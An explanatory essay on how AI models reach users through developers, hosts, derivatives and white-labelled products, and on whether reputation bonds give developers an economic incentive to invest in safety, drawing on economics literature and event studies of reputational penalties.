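# Reputation bonds and developer accountability for downstream AI model behaviour

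## How a model reaches users and whose name it carries

The company that trains an AI model is often not the one that sells it to users. Other firms may run the model on their own computers, alter it, or build it into a product with a different brand. When such a model gives dangerous advice or leaks a customer's data, it can be hard to say which company should answer for the failure and which had a reason to prevent it. One possible reason is that a company loses future business if customers blame it for a failure, so the profit at stake can act as a bond for good behaviour (a reputation bond). How well this works depends on whether anyone traces the failure to the company that trained the model, and on whether that company could have done much about it. Both vary with how the model reaches its users.

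### Four routes from one model

Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, is a good example because people outside IBM have copied and altered it many times. IBM is the model's developer, meaning the company that trained it and first released it. In training, a computer processes an enormous amount of text and gradually adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, until they yield good predictions of what comes next. Granite is a model with open weights because IBM has put the file of weights on Hugging Face, the main public website for sharing models. Anyone with that file and a powerful enough machine can run the model.

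The most direct way for IBM to reach users is through a service it runs itself. People use the service through a web page, or another company's software sends it requests through an API (application programming interface), which lets programs exchange requests and answers. IBM writes the system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before the user's text. It can also filter the answers, retrain the model or withdraw it. Complaints go to IBM, and the page carries IBM's trademark, a name or sign legally reserved to one seller so that buyers can tell whose goods they are getting. OpenAI runs ChatGPT Agent, which can browse websites and fill in forms for a user, in the same way. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI controls both the model and the software around it and can see how people use the product, so in principle it can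 coordinate safety from end to end. Developers of most chat agents cannot do this because they rely on another company's model.

On the second route, a host downloads Granite and serves it unmodified. A host is a company that runs another company's open-weight model and sells access to it. The weights are IBM's, but IBM cannot switch this copy off and does not see the requests. The host chooses any filters and default system prompt. Since hosts compete partly on which models they carry, the customer will usually see the host's brand with the name "Granite" beside it.

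The third route is through a derivative, a model that someone has made by further training or otherwise altering an existing one. The usual method is fine-tuning, a second and much smaller round of training on specialised material such as medical notes, which changes the model's weights. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps the family trees of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and includes 146 derivatives of Granite 3.1, spread over five generations. Eighteen descend directly from IBM's release. Five are fine-tunes and thirteen are quantizations, copies that store each weight with less precision so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tunes, have descendants of their own, so nearly all the family's later growth comes from models that IBM did not make. The tree contains only the relationships that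 uploaders recorded, so the true family may be larger.

A derivative can be more dangerous than its parent even if nobody intends it. According to Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, this can happen when a modification makes the model more capable or weakens the original developer's safeguards. For instance, a developer might train its model to refuse requests for help with chemical weapons, and later fine-tuning could override that training. The original developer is unlikely to foresee every such change. The maker of the derivative also picks its name, which may or may not include "Granite".

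The last route is the white-labelled product. Suppose a bank builds an assistant on Granite, names it after the bank and does not tell customers whose model it runs on. The bank is then a deployer, a company that offers users a product built on a model. It writes the system prompt, connects the assistant to its own records and takes the complaints. A deployer does not need open weights for this, since it can rent a closed model through an API and add its own brand. The practice is older than ChatGPT. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) mentions exam-monitoring software that repackaged Amazon's facial recognition for universities, and copywriting tools that repackaged OpenAI's GPT-3.

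| Route | Who can change the model's behaviour | Who sees its failures | Whose name the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | The developer | The developer | The developer's |
| Host running unmodified open weights | The host, through filters and system prompt; the developer only in its next release | The host; the developer hears what others report | The host's, usually with the model's name beside it |
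| Fine-tuned derivative | The maker of the derivative, through the weights, and then whoever runs it | Whoever runs it | The derivative's, which may include the original model's name |
| White-labelled product | The deployer, through system prompt and surrounding software; also the developer, if the model runs behind its API | The deployer; the developer may see requests but seldom what came of them | The deployer's |

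On the second and fourth routes, whether users see the developer's name doesn't show how much power the developer has to prevent harm. A host's customers may still see the developer's model name although the developer no longer controls that copy. Users of a white-labelled product built on an API never see the developer's name, yet the developer keeps a good deal of power. As Cobbe and colleagues explain, a company that serves its model through an API keeps it on infrastructure it controls, sets the terms of use, and reserves the right to change or withdraw the service. It typically also disclaims legal responsibility for what customers do with the service.

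Real supply chains also combine these routes. A fine-tuned Granite model can run on a host's machines inside a white-labelled product, so that four companies are involved before it reaches the user. A company can have more than one role. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, record that IBM rents models from OpenAI when its clients' applications need a larger one, and that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, got access to OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft's cloud business.

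### How common the chains are

About 20% of EU enterprises with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier, according to Eurostat figures in Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025). The figure does not separate firms by how they obtained AI, but few can have trained a large model of their own, because most companies lack the necessary data, expertise and computing power.

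The best evidence on finished products is Staufer and colleagues' index of 30 prominent AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with limited human involvement. Nearly all of them rely on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. Only those three developers and the Chinese companies in the index run their own models. Nine of the 30 products let the customer choose among models from different suppliers, so the model behind a given brand may differ from one customer to the next. And 21 have no documented practice of telling users or third parties by default that they are dealing with an AI, let alone whose AI it is. The index covers products that, as of the end of 2025, attracted heavy public interest or came from well-funded or otherwise significant companies, so it describes the top of the market rather than the average chatbot on a shop's website.

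Cen and colleagues looked more widely, using a language model to extract business relationships from more than 13,000 public documents, mostly news articles, press releases and company blogs, dated between November 2022 and October 2026. After filtering, the network had 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links. The part that concerns AI models has 1,204 companies, and the best-connected tenth hold 84.6% of the links. The Gini coefficient is 0.873, on a scale where 0 means every company has an equal share and 1 means a single company has everything.

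Their other measure is easier to picture. If *s* is each company's share of all the ties, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index is the sum of the squared shares,

HHI = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²,

and its reciprocal gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same concentration. For AI models the index is 0.036 and the reciprocal about 28. So a field of 1,204 companies is as concentrated as one in which 28 equals shared all the business relationships.

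These results call for some caution, because the researchers began their search from 36 large model providers, which were bound to look central as a result. A tie also counts the same whether it is worth billions or very little, and Cen and colleagues think that weighting by revenue would probably show more concentration. The trend in concentration is less clear than the level. Across the whole network, the Gini coefficient and the top tenth's share have drifted upward since the end of 2023, which suggests more concentration, but the equivalent number of equal companies has also risen, which suggests less. The extraction seems sound. Of 50 relationships that the researchers checked by hand, 45 were right in every detail, one had the wrong status, and the sources for the other four were no longer available.

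Open-weight models reach users rather differently. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models from Hugging Face. Companies' models accounted for 69% of downloads up to 2022 and 37% in 2025, while the share for models from unaffiliated individuals rose from 17% to 39%. Intermediaries have also emerged between developers and users. Three groups that mainly convert other people's models into more convenient formats accounted for more than 22% of downloads of new models in the year to August 2025, compared with 14% for the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen combined. One of that year's ten most downloaded models was a repackaged copy of Wan 2.1, a Chinese video model, whose title kept the original name and added the word "repackaged".

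Researchers who count downloads of an adapted model can credit them either to the adapter or to the company that built the original. Longpre and colleagues consider both methods valid and use different ones for different analyses. Users who want to assign blame for a bad answer face much the same choice, with less information.

Downloads are also a poor guide to how many people each route serves. A host might download a model once and use it to answer requests from a million customers, while a hobbyist might download one and never run it. Closed models do not appear in the count. The studies show that chains are common and that most commercial chains begin with one of a small number of developers, but they do not give the share of users on each route.

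### The accountability horizon

Companies in a chain usually know whom they deal with directly and may know whom those partners deal with in turn, but they tend not to know who is involved beyond that. Cobbe and colleagues called this limit the accountability horizon, "the point beyond which an actor cannot 'see'". Where it falls depends on the company and the chain.

A developer cannot see far enough down the supply chain to know what people do with its model. IBM may know that a software firm pays for access to Granite without knowing that the firm's customers include a clinic, or what the clinic asks the model. Identity checks on new customers and automated monitoring of requests would help, but Cobbe and colleagues expect them to let the developer see only a step or two further. With open weights, the developer sees even less, because no requests pass through its machines.

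A deployer cannot see how the model came to behave as it does. It seldom has access to details of training and testing, and developers have been publishing less of this information. Among the downloads that Longpre and colleagues studied in detail, the share that were of models with available training data fell from 79% in 2022 to about 39% by 2025. A deployer that has the weights still cannot read the training data off them. Derivatives tend to be documented even less thoroughly. Their model cards, which describe what a model is for and how it performs, are on average about half as long as those of their parents, and Laufer and colleagues found wording that indicates automatic generation in roughly 30% of them.

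Several of these gaps appear together in Breeze, a platform sold by the business software company HubSpot. Client firms use it to build office agents by filling in templates, and it runs only on OpenAI's models. HubSpot cannot anticipate every way a client will use an agent, and the client cannot inspect the underlying model. Staufer and colleagues call the finished agent a joint product of HubSpot and the client, neither of which fully controls or fully sees the other's part. OpenAI is one step further removed from the finished agent.

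*AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) represents the supply chain mathematically as a graph in which each point is a model or a dataset and each arrow runs from an ingredient to what someone made from it. A company knows the ancestors of its product only up to *m* steps back. For example, the maker of a healthcare app might fine-tune another company's language model on a hospital's records. If the language model's developer had already trained on some of the same records, the app could be overconfident about those cases, and its maker would not know to look for the problem.

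Control can be lost in the same way. They define control over a product as dispersed when some change to its ancestors, within *m* steps, would alter the product's behaviour in a way its own maker could not reverse. For example, after an update to a rented model, the deployer may find that rewriting its system prompt does not restore the old behaviour and that the only remedy is to find another supplier.

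This makes it hard to prevent harm as well as to assign blame. Judging a product's risk requires knowing both how the model was made and where it will be used, and Cobbe and colleagues argue that in many chains no company knows enough about both. That seems right for the longer chains, but less convincing for a large deployer that rents a model directly from its developer and can ask questions before signing. A small customer on standard terms has little chance to do so.

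Users often have a limited view of the companies behind a product, as Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) observe in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*. The output may not help them identify the model, because different models can produce the same text. A customer who gets a harmful answer from the bank's assistant knows the bank, but IBM's name will come up only if somebody else finds the connection and makes it public. That has become easier for deals on the public record, since anyone can now search the network that Cen and colleagues published, but the network does not include private agreements.

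IBM's reputation is clearly at risk when its own service fails. It is much less clear what IBM would lose if the failure came from a host's badly configured copy, a stranger's fifth-generation derivative, or a bank's assistant that is built on Granite but never mentions it. In some of these cases, IBM could also do little to prevent the harm. Which routes to users give a developer a reputational reason to prevent harm?

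## How a name works as a bond

A bank choosing a model for its assistant cannot tell which one is safest by testing them, because it can try a few hundred questions and a serious failure might come on the ten-thousandth. Buyers of medicines and car brakes face a similar problem, and economists have long asked why the sellers of such goods don't cut corners and keep the savings. Fear of lawsuits is one reason, and the reputation bond is another. Whether the bond gives an AI developer a reason to spend on safety depends on how the threat of lost profit works.

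### Why buyers pay more for a trusted seller

The standard account is Klein and Leffler's *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981). To isolate the effect of reputation, they left out the courts and assumed that managers care only about money. Buyers in their model can recognise the lowest quality before they pay, but cannot distinguish between higher levels. They know whose product they bought and share information freely, so if a seller cheats one customer, all the others know by the next time they buy.

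Even such perfect gossip doesn't keep sellers honest if competition has pushed the price down to the cost of making the product properly. At that price an honest seller earns nothing above its costs, so it loses nothing when its customers leave, but it can profit by selling one round of shoddy goods at the full price. Every seller would therefore cheat. Buyers can work this out, so they will pay only for the quality they can check in advance. The better product then disappears from the market, even though some buyers would have paid what it cost to make.

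The way out is a higher price. Suppose that customers' trust lets a developer earn a premium of $10 million a year above its costs, and that the developer discounts future money at 10% a year. If the premium continues indefinitely, its present value is

$10 million ÷ 0.10 = $100 million.

This is the developer's reputation bond. If every customer would leave after the developer cheated, it would do better to stay honest when cheating brings in $60 million in today's money, but better to cheat when it brings in $120 million. At this discount rate, a year of cheating has to yield more than eleven times the profit of an honest year to be more profitable than staying honest.

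Klein and Leffler compare the premium to "protection money". Customers have to pay a larger premium when interest rates are high, because future profits then count for less, and when they buy rarely, because a seller can cheat for longer before losing any sales. The premium also has to be larger when the quality customers want is far above the quality they can check.

A reputation bond has some advantages over pledged property. Mann (1999), in *Verification Institutions in Financing Transactions*, a study of how lenders come to trust borrowers, points out that it ties up no assets that the company could use in its business. The company can put the same reputation behind many deals at once, and it can lose far more than the sum at stake in any of them. A company that fails a customer with a $20 subscription could lose $100 million if other customers hear of the failure and care about it.

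A price premium may not keep a software seller honest, because a seller who cheats can increase output as well as cut quality, and a higher price makes that more tempting. Klein and Leffler calculate that, at an interest rate of 5%, some premium will be high enough to keep a seller honest as long as cheating would not raise its output by more than 20 times. Few factories could expand that much. But where a seller can expand low-quality output at almost no cost, no premium is enough. Their example is money, which costs almost nothing to print and which governments usually supply. A company selling copies of a model's weights would be in a similar position. A company selling answers through an API would have less of this problem, since every answer uses computing power.

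They also assume that a disgraced seller cannot start again in the same business under a new name. That is reasonable for IBM, but much less so for someone who uploads derivative models to Hugging Face under a pseudonym.

### How the premium survives competition

Klein and Leffler explain why competition need not eliminate the premium that serves as the bond. If a trusted developer earns $10 million a year above its costs, rivals could offer equal care and try to undercut it. But buyers who understand the temptation to cheat will not trust a price below the level that keeps sellers honest, because a seller charging less has too little to lose. Companies therefore compete in other ways, such as spending on logos, shopfronts and advertising that would be worthless to them if they lost their good name. This spending absorbs the profit that would otherwise attract newcomers. It also gives buyers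 some idea of how much future profit is at stake, since a company would be foolish to spend heavily on a name it planned to ruin soon.

Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, explained the premium as a return on an earlier investment. A newcomer has no record, so it must at first sell good products at the price of bad ones. The working version of the paper, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980), gives the arithmetic, which is easiest to follow with small numbers. Suppose that a careful version of a product costs $10 to make, a careless one costs $6, and the interest rate is 10% per period. A newcomer making the careful version sells its first unit for $6 and loses $4. To earn a normal return on that $4 it needs 40 cents in every later period, so it will enter the market if it can expect a price of $10.40. In general,

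price = careful cost + *r* × (careful cost − careless cost),

where *r* is the interest rate per period.

The same price is just high enough to keep an established seller honest. A seller that switched to the careless version would make $4.40 once and then have to leave the market. If it stays honest, it makes 40 cents now and 40 cents in every future period, which is also worth $4.40. Sellers would cheat at any lower price, and newcomers would enter at any higher one. The premium therefore survives free entry, even though a company makes only a normal return over its lifetime once its early losses are included.

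Two variations on this sum are useful for AI. Regulation can make reputation cheaper to rely on: if the law sets a minimum standard, so that even the careless version costs $8 to make, cheating saves less and the premium falls from 40 cents to 20. The premium rises when buyers are slow to find out what they bought. If they always learn the truth but only after five periods, it has to be $2.44. If they have only a one-in-ten chance of learning it in any period, it has to be $4, ten times the original. Some buyers will refuse to pay that much and settle for something worse, although they would have chosen the careful version at cost.

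### Putting an old name on a new product

IBM had a large business long before it released Granite, and putting its name on the model exposed some of that business to the model's failures. Economists call a name that covers several products an umbrella brand. In 1988 the economist Birger Wernerfelt described the practice as a way of posting a bond. In the terms used here it is a reputation bond, because the company hands over no money. A seller knows better than its customers whether a new product is any good. If it puts a respected name on a bad one, customers who find out will think less of the old products too. Only a seller confident in the new product should take that risk, so customers can treat the shared name as evidence of quality. *Brand Alliances as Signals of Product Quality*, an article on companies that combine their brands, quotes Wernerfelt's point that a false signal leaves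 the sender worse off "than if he had sent no signal".

This argument assumed that launching a product under an old name costs more than inventing a new one, but marketing people usually report the opposite. If the old name is also cheaper, sellers of bad products will want to use it too, and customers can infer little from it. Sridhar Moorthy, another marketing scholar, showed in 2012 that the signal then works only in rather special circumstances. Wernerfelt replied in *On Brand Extension as a Signal of Product Quality* (2012), admitting to never having liked the assumption but arguing that sharing a name has less obvious drawbacks. For instance, it can blur the old product's image and limit the company's freedom to change prices later. Wernerfelt had also discussed the subject with marketing managers for 25 years, and they often described their intentions in ways that were hard to interpret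 as anything but signalling. This is suggestive, but customers can ignore a signal that managers intend.

In Wernerfelt's model, the seller's product is already good or bad, and the seller uses the name to reveal which. A developer deciding how much to spend on safety is closer to the seller in Klein and Leffler's model, who chooses the quality each time. For this second kind of seller, Rasmusen (2016), in *Leveraging of Reputation through Umbrella Branding*, worked out when profit from an old product can act as a bond for the quality of a new one.

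Suppose a company would gain $60 million by cheating on an old product but lose future profit worth $100 million. Cheating on a new product would gain $50 million and lose $20 million, so a company that sold only the new product would cheat. If one company sells both under the same name, its best way to cheat is on both at once, which gains $110 million and loses $120 million. It stays honest because the $40 million to spare on the old product covers the $30 million shortfall on the new one. In a competitive market there would be nothing to spare, because new competitors would have pushed the old product's premium down to the minimum needed to keep the company honest. Rasmusen concludes that only a company with a monopoly on at least one product can extend its reputation in this way.

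On this reasoning, a large company with a dominant older business can stake more on a model than the model will ever earn, while a start-up with a single model cannot. But this works only if customers respond to a model's failure by buying less of everything the company sells. Rasmusen cites an analysis of supermarket scanner data by Swaminathan and colleagues, in which a failed new product reduced purchases of the parent brand among its existing customers. Shoppers can easily switch groceries, but a bank that runs its accounts on IBM mainframes is unlikely to replace them because of bad advice from IBM's Granite model.

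A shared name also helps most when customers have a moderate chance of noticing poor quality. *Umbrella Branding and the Provision of Quality* (2004) identifies a middle range of detection in which a company makes good products under a shared name but would make bad ones under separate names. This makes sense, because a company that is nearly always caught already has enough reason to make good products under separate names, while one that is almost never caught risks little even under a shared name.

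### When a safety measure pays

In these models the company whose name is on the product also controls its quality. Klein and Leffler saw that this is often untrue in practice, because independent retailers can spoil a product without owning any share in its trademark. Their example is Coors, an American brewer whose unpasteurised beer had to stay cold. Coors appears to have given wholesalers exclusive territories and set minimum shop prices, which made the beer profitable enough to give distributors a reason to refrigerate it. A host that runs Granite on badly configured machines is rather like a shop that fails to keep the beer cold. Because IBM has published the weights, it has no similar way to give the host a reason to take care.

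For an AI developer, then, a simple test combines the size of the bond with the chance of blame and the power to prevent a failure. A safety measure pays for itself through reputation when

Δ*p* × *a* × *L* ≥ *c*.

Here Δ*p* is how much the measure reduces the chance of a serious failure, so it represents the developer's control. Attribution, *a*, is the probability that the people whose business matters trace the failure to the developer. *L* is the profit the developer loses if they do, and *c* is the cost of the measure.

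Without *a*, the test is a rough version of a standard result. In MacLeod's survey *Reputations, Relationships and the Enforcement of Incomplete Contracts* (2006), a seller improves quality until the cost of a further small improvement equals the resulting increase in the chance of a good outcome, multiplied by the discounted value of keeping the customer. MacLeod's buyer deals directly with the seller and so always knows whom to blame. That is often untrue in an AI supply chain, so the test needs *a*.

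In this example, a developer with a $100 million bond is considering a $5 million programme of safety training. All the figures are invented.

| Route | Δ*p* | *a* | Expected loss avoided | Worth $5 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | 0.10 | 1 | $10 million | Yes |
| White-labelled product | 0.10 | 0.1 | $1 million | No |
| Derivative that undoes most of the training | 0.01 | 1 | $1 million | No |

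On its own service, the developer's training cuts the chance of a serious failure by ten percentage points, and the developer takes the blame for any that occur. The training works just as well in the white-labelled product, but the developer is blamed for only one failure in ten. Everyone blames the developer for the derivative's failures, perhaps because the derivative kept the original name, but someone else's fine-tuning has removed nine-tenths of the training's benefit.

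The last case shows that a company can have a lot to lose and still have little reason to take care. A failure of the derivative would cost the developer the full $100 million, as would a failure of its own service. But training can barely change the odds of the derivative failing, so the developer might do better to spend the money on keeping its name off other people's models.

With *L* at $100 million and *c* at $5 million, the measure pays only if Δ*p* × *a* is at least 0.05. It would pay under white-labelling if half of all failures were attributed to the developer, and for the derivative if half of the training's effect survived. Otherwise, the bond would have to be worth $500 million. The loss reaches $100 million only if every customer leaves. If a fifth of them leave, *L* is $20 million and the measure fails even on the developer's own service, so the result depends heavily on how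 many customers leave after a failure.

The table also treats each route as if the developer had to pay for safety training separately. Safety training happens once, before release, and goes out with every copy of the model. A developer that uses all three routes would compare the $5 million cost with a combined benefit of at most $12 million, and would go ahead. Users of white-labelled products can therefore benefit from care that the developer took for the sake of its own customers. This does not extend to measures specific to their route, such as checking how a deployer has set up its product, because the benefit from that route alone has to cover the cost.

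A developer can also profit from safety when its reputation is not at stake. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a provider that sells access to a language model to several competing firms. One example is a group of travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agencies bear all the costs of such accidents and the provider suffers no direct damage to its reputation, so *a* is zero. The provider still invests in safety because the agencies will pay a higher fee for a safer model that saves them money. But it may invest less than is best for the industry as a whole, since it captures only part of the gain.

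In the white-labelled case, $4 million in extra fees would therefore be enough to make the measure worthwhile. However, Tsoy's model covers everyday errors but not catastrophic ones. In the model, firms also know how much the provider's investment will reduce their costs. Real deployers seldom know this, and they will not pay much extra for safety they cannot verify.

### Conditions that may not hold for AI

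A reputation bond works only if customers return often enough that losing them would hurt the company, can see failures, and care about the harm. The company must also value later profits enough to give up quick gains, and its name must earn a premium that it could lose.

Repeat custom is the least doubtful of these. People pay for chatbots by the month, and software firms pay for API access as they use it, so an unhappy customer can leave within weeks. Mann adds that reputation works best with large commercial buyers, because they employ specialists who track suppliers' records. Many of the developers' customers are companies of this kind. However, several of the agent products described earlier let customers switch among rival models, and if this competition drives prices down to cost, a developer loses little when a customer leaves. Developers of open weights lose no payments when people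 stop using a model they downloaded for free.

Visibility is much more doubtful. Reputation works well in lending partly because a missed payment is a plain fact. Mann describes a Japanese system in which banks had to notify a central clearing house whenever a business failed to pay a promissory note on time. A leaked customer database is almost as clear. But a chatbot's confident, wrong answer about a drug dose may go unnoticed, and if the patient becomes ill, people may not connect the illness with the chatbot. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. The effect could be large, since in Shapiro's arithmetic a one-in-ten chance of discovery meant a tenfold premium.

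Even a visible failure can be hard to interpret. In Klein and Leffler's model, a seller that delivers what it promised never loses its customers. MacLeod calls this an extreme assumption, because careful sellers have failures too. In the own-service case above, the safety training might cut the chance of a serious failure from 30% to 20%. If customers left after any such failure, the developer would still lose its business one time in five, despite having done the training. But if customers forgive too readily, careless developers can pass off their failures as bad luck. MacLeod discusses warranties as a possible remedy. A seller that promises to compensate customers for defects needs to lose its good name only if it refuses to pay, and it is much easier to establish that a seller refused to pay than whether it took enough care.

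Customers may also be indifferent to a failure that hurts somebody else. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, compare this with a recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens over a possible brake fault, which endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the cars' buyers. The buyers at least shared the danger, whereas a police force that buys facial recognition does not suffer when the system violates a bystander's privacy, and a fraudster who uses a chatbot to write convincing emails would see better safeguards as a defect. *L* also does not grow with the harm, so the same $100 million is at stake whether a failure injures ten people or does more damage than the company could ever pay for.

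Even if customers are indifferent, other people's opinions count. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) suggests that a reputation for safe development probably helps a company hire the best people as well as win customers. If researchers would refuse to work for a developer whose model had hurt outsiders, their refusal belongs in *L* too. Askell and colleagues also point out that the people who run AI companies care about more than profit. A test based on profit alone is therefore somewhat pessimistic.

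A race among developers could undermine the long horizon that the bond depends on. Klein and Leffler show that if everyone knows when a company will stop trading, no premium can keep it honest. It will cheat in the last period because it has no later sales to lose. Buyers foresee this and stop paying extra, which makes the period before effectively the last, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. If the end date is uncertain, a premium can still keep the company honest, but the bond is worth less. If there is a 20% chance each year that a rival will take the developer's market for good, the $10 million premium is worth about $27 million instead of $100 million. The safety measure on the developer's own service then saves $2.7 million and is no longer worth its cost.

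A race to market can also make safety work more expensive. *Both eyes open* (2023) models competition between AI companies as a game in which companies that skip safety work usually reach the market first and win the large prize. Delay can matter even when the prize is modest. On its own service, the developer gained $10 million from the safety measure, which cost $5 million. If the work also delayed the release, and the delay lost more than $5 million in early sales, a developer interested only in profit would skip it.

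It is less certain that AI development is a race of this kind. Askell and colleagues present their race as a pessimistic scenario and note that latecomers often do better than pioneers, for example by copying the pioneers' research and learning from their mistakes. They also doubt that the race has a finish line. If companies must keep competing for customers, later business still matters, and a company with a comfortable lead has less reason to trade safety for speed.

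The bond is also worth more if the developer expects its premium to grow. With expected growth of 5% a year, a $10 million premium makes the bond worth $200 million, and the measure on the developer's own service saves $20 million. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) acknowledged that the risk of losing users' trust might give developers a stronger incentive to invest in safety than short-term competition would suggest. It left open whether this effect or that of competition was larger, because direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking.

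## What failures cost the companies whose names are attached

Economists have measured the cost of a damaged reputation mainly in older industries and through share prices. A share price reflects investors' expectations of a company's future earnings. If a scandal seems likely to drive customers away, the price falls within days, long before the lost sales show up in the accounts. The fall is therefore a rough estimate of the profit a company loses when people blame it for a failure, which is *L* in the incentive test.

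### Telling a lost reputation from a fine

Share prices also fall because investors expect fines, compensation and lawsuits, so researchers have to subtract these to measure the loss of reputation. This is difficult in American cases because news of the investigation, charges, settlement and lawsuits can come out over several years, and investors revise their estimates each time. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, avoided the problem by using British cases. From 2001 to early 2011, Britain's financial regulator and the London Stock Exchange normally did not disclose an investigation until it was finished. They then announced the misconduct and the exact penalty in one statement, and shareholders almost never sued afterwards.

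The researchers started with 341 announcements and kept the 83 that concerned listed companies or their subsidiaries. They then dropped every case in which the news had leaked, the compensation was unclear, the company had changed hands or other company news came out at the same time. That left 40. For each one they worked out how the share usually moved with the market over about a year, and calculated the abnormal return on each day around the announcement:

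*AR* = *R* − (*α* + *β* × *R*ₘ).

Here *R* is the share's return on that day, *R*ₘ is the market's return, and *α* and *β* describe the usual relation between the two. They added up the abnormal returns from the day before the announcement to the day after, subtracted the fine and the compensation, and attributed the rest to reputation.

| Victims | Cases | Abnormal change in market value | Fines and compensation | Change attributed to reputation |
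|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers or investors | 26 | −2.62% | 0.31% | −2.31% |
| Third parties | 14 | +0.24% | 0.19% | +0.43% (not statistically significant) |
| All | 40 | −1.68% | 0.27% | −1.41% |

At these rates, a company worth £10 billion that mistreated its customers would lose about £231 million on top of the penalty. Across all 40 cases, the reputational loss was roughly nine times the average fine, or five times fines and compensation combined.

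The difference between the two groups of victims matters more here than the average. Typical offences against customers were selling them unsuitable mortgage investments and publishing misleading advertisements. Offences against third parties included weak checks on money laundering and failures to report trades. Share prices did not fall after offences against third parties, although the fines were slightly larger relative to the companies' size. The small rise in share prices may reflect relief that the news wasn't about customers. This makes sense if reputation is a forecast of how a company will treat the people it deals with. Savers who learn that their bank mis-sold investments have reason to worry about their own, but they learn little about how the bank will treat them from news that it failed to stop a money launderer.

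Armour and colleagues found that share prices fell no further after offences that clearly made money, such as mis-selling, than after lapses that did not, such as poor protection of customers' data. They made the comparison to check whether the falls had nothing to do with reputation and instead reflected the profit a company loses when it has to give up a lucrative abuse, which should lower its share price even if no customer cares.

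Forty cases is a small sample, and the size of the loss is less certain than the contrast. When the researchers put 40 of the excluded cases back, the average fall for harm to customers or investors shrank to 1.32% and was no longer statistically significant on one of their two tests. In six of the 26 cases, the company was late in giving the stock market important news, which hurts shareholders more than customers. The study also provides no evidence about attribution, because the regulator named the company in every case.

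### Harm to people who buy nothing

Pollution mostly hurts people who have no dealings with the polluter, so it is a good test of the British result. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that American companies lost significant market value when they broke environmental laws. The losses were about the size of the legal penalties, so investors seem to have expected little further loss from damage to the companies' reputations.

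*The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, a summary by the investment manager Mirova, describes a study of 478 violations between 1980 and 2000. Share values fell by an average of 1.69% when a newspaper first reported an allegation and 1.58% when the authorities announced formal charges. For the 148 events with penalty records, penalties averaged 2.26% of the company's market value, while share values fell by an average of 0.62%. When the researchers excluded cases that first became public at settlement, about a fifth of the loss remained to be attributed to reputation, and that amount was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Earlier work on fraud, where the victims usually do business with the company, put the reputational share of the penalty above 90%.

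As Mirova points out, the data end before social media and came from a single newspaper. Public anger might spread further now. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019) partly tested this in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*. They reproduced the original result, then repeated the analysis on more recent violations. Share prices fell by less than before, and the reputational part of the fall was again insignificant.

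Armour and colleagues concluded on the economics website VoxEU that regulators should impose much larger penalties when the victims are third parties, because reputational losses add nothing to the fine in those cases. The same reasoning applies when an AI model harms people who are not its developer's customers, such as fraud victims.

### What companies tell investors about AI

American listed companies have to warn investors about any risk that a reasonable investor would consider important. If AI harms cost companies money, those warnings should mention them. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) tested this with 9,001 AI incidents from public databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies. They used language models to sort the incidents and the warnings into the same 24 types of risk, and checked samples by hand. For each incident, they then looked at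 whether the company had warned of that type of risk beforehand or did so in its next filing.

Company filings from both before and after the incident were available for 1,901 incidents. In half of these, the company never mentioned the type of risk involved. The filings covered 67% of system failures (errors, malfunctions and security weaknesses) but 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation or damage to the news media. In November 2024, for example, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and filings by Alphabet, Google's parent company, already warned about that kind of output. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, but Alphabet's filings did not mention that type of risk.

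This could mean that companies warn about some risks more often than others, regardless of what happens to them. To test this, the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within the same year 1,000 times. Companies had actually warned in advance of 1% of the harms to society, compared with 29% under random matching. The gap also appeared within the 13 companies that had incidents of both kinds, so differences between careful and careless companies don't explain it.

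The pattern looks much like the one for banks and polluters, but Allmendinger and colleagues observed warnings, not costs. A company may have lost money over an incident without disclosing it, or issued a warning that took its lawyers little time to write. Company size also makes the warnings harder to interpret. A failure that would ruin a start-up may be too small to matter to Apple's shareholders, and Apple had a relevant warning on file in only 12 of the 72 cases in which its AI systems were involved in an incident.

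Companies' warnings now cover far more AI incidents. The share of incidents with no matching warning fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. The wording suggests that broad warnings may explain this better than an expectation that AI failures will be expensive. Only 23 of the 1,901 incidents led a company to rewrite a warning to refer to what had happened. In a sample of matched warnings that the researchers checked, almost half of the valid matches relied on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole.

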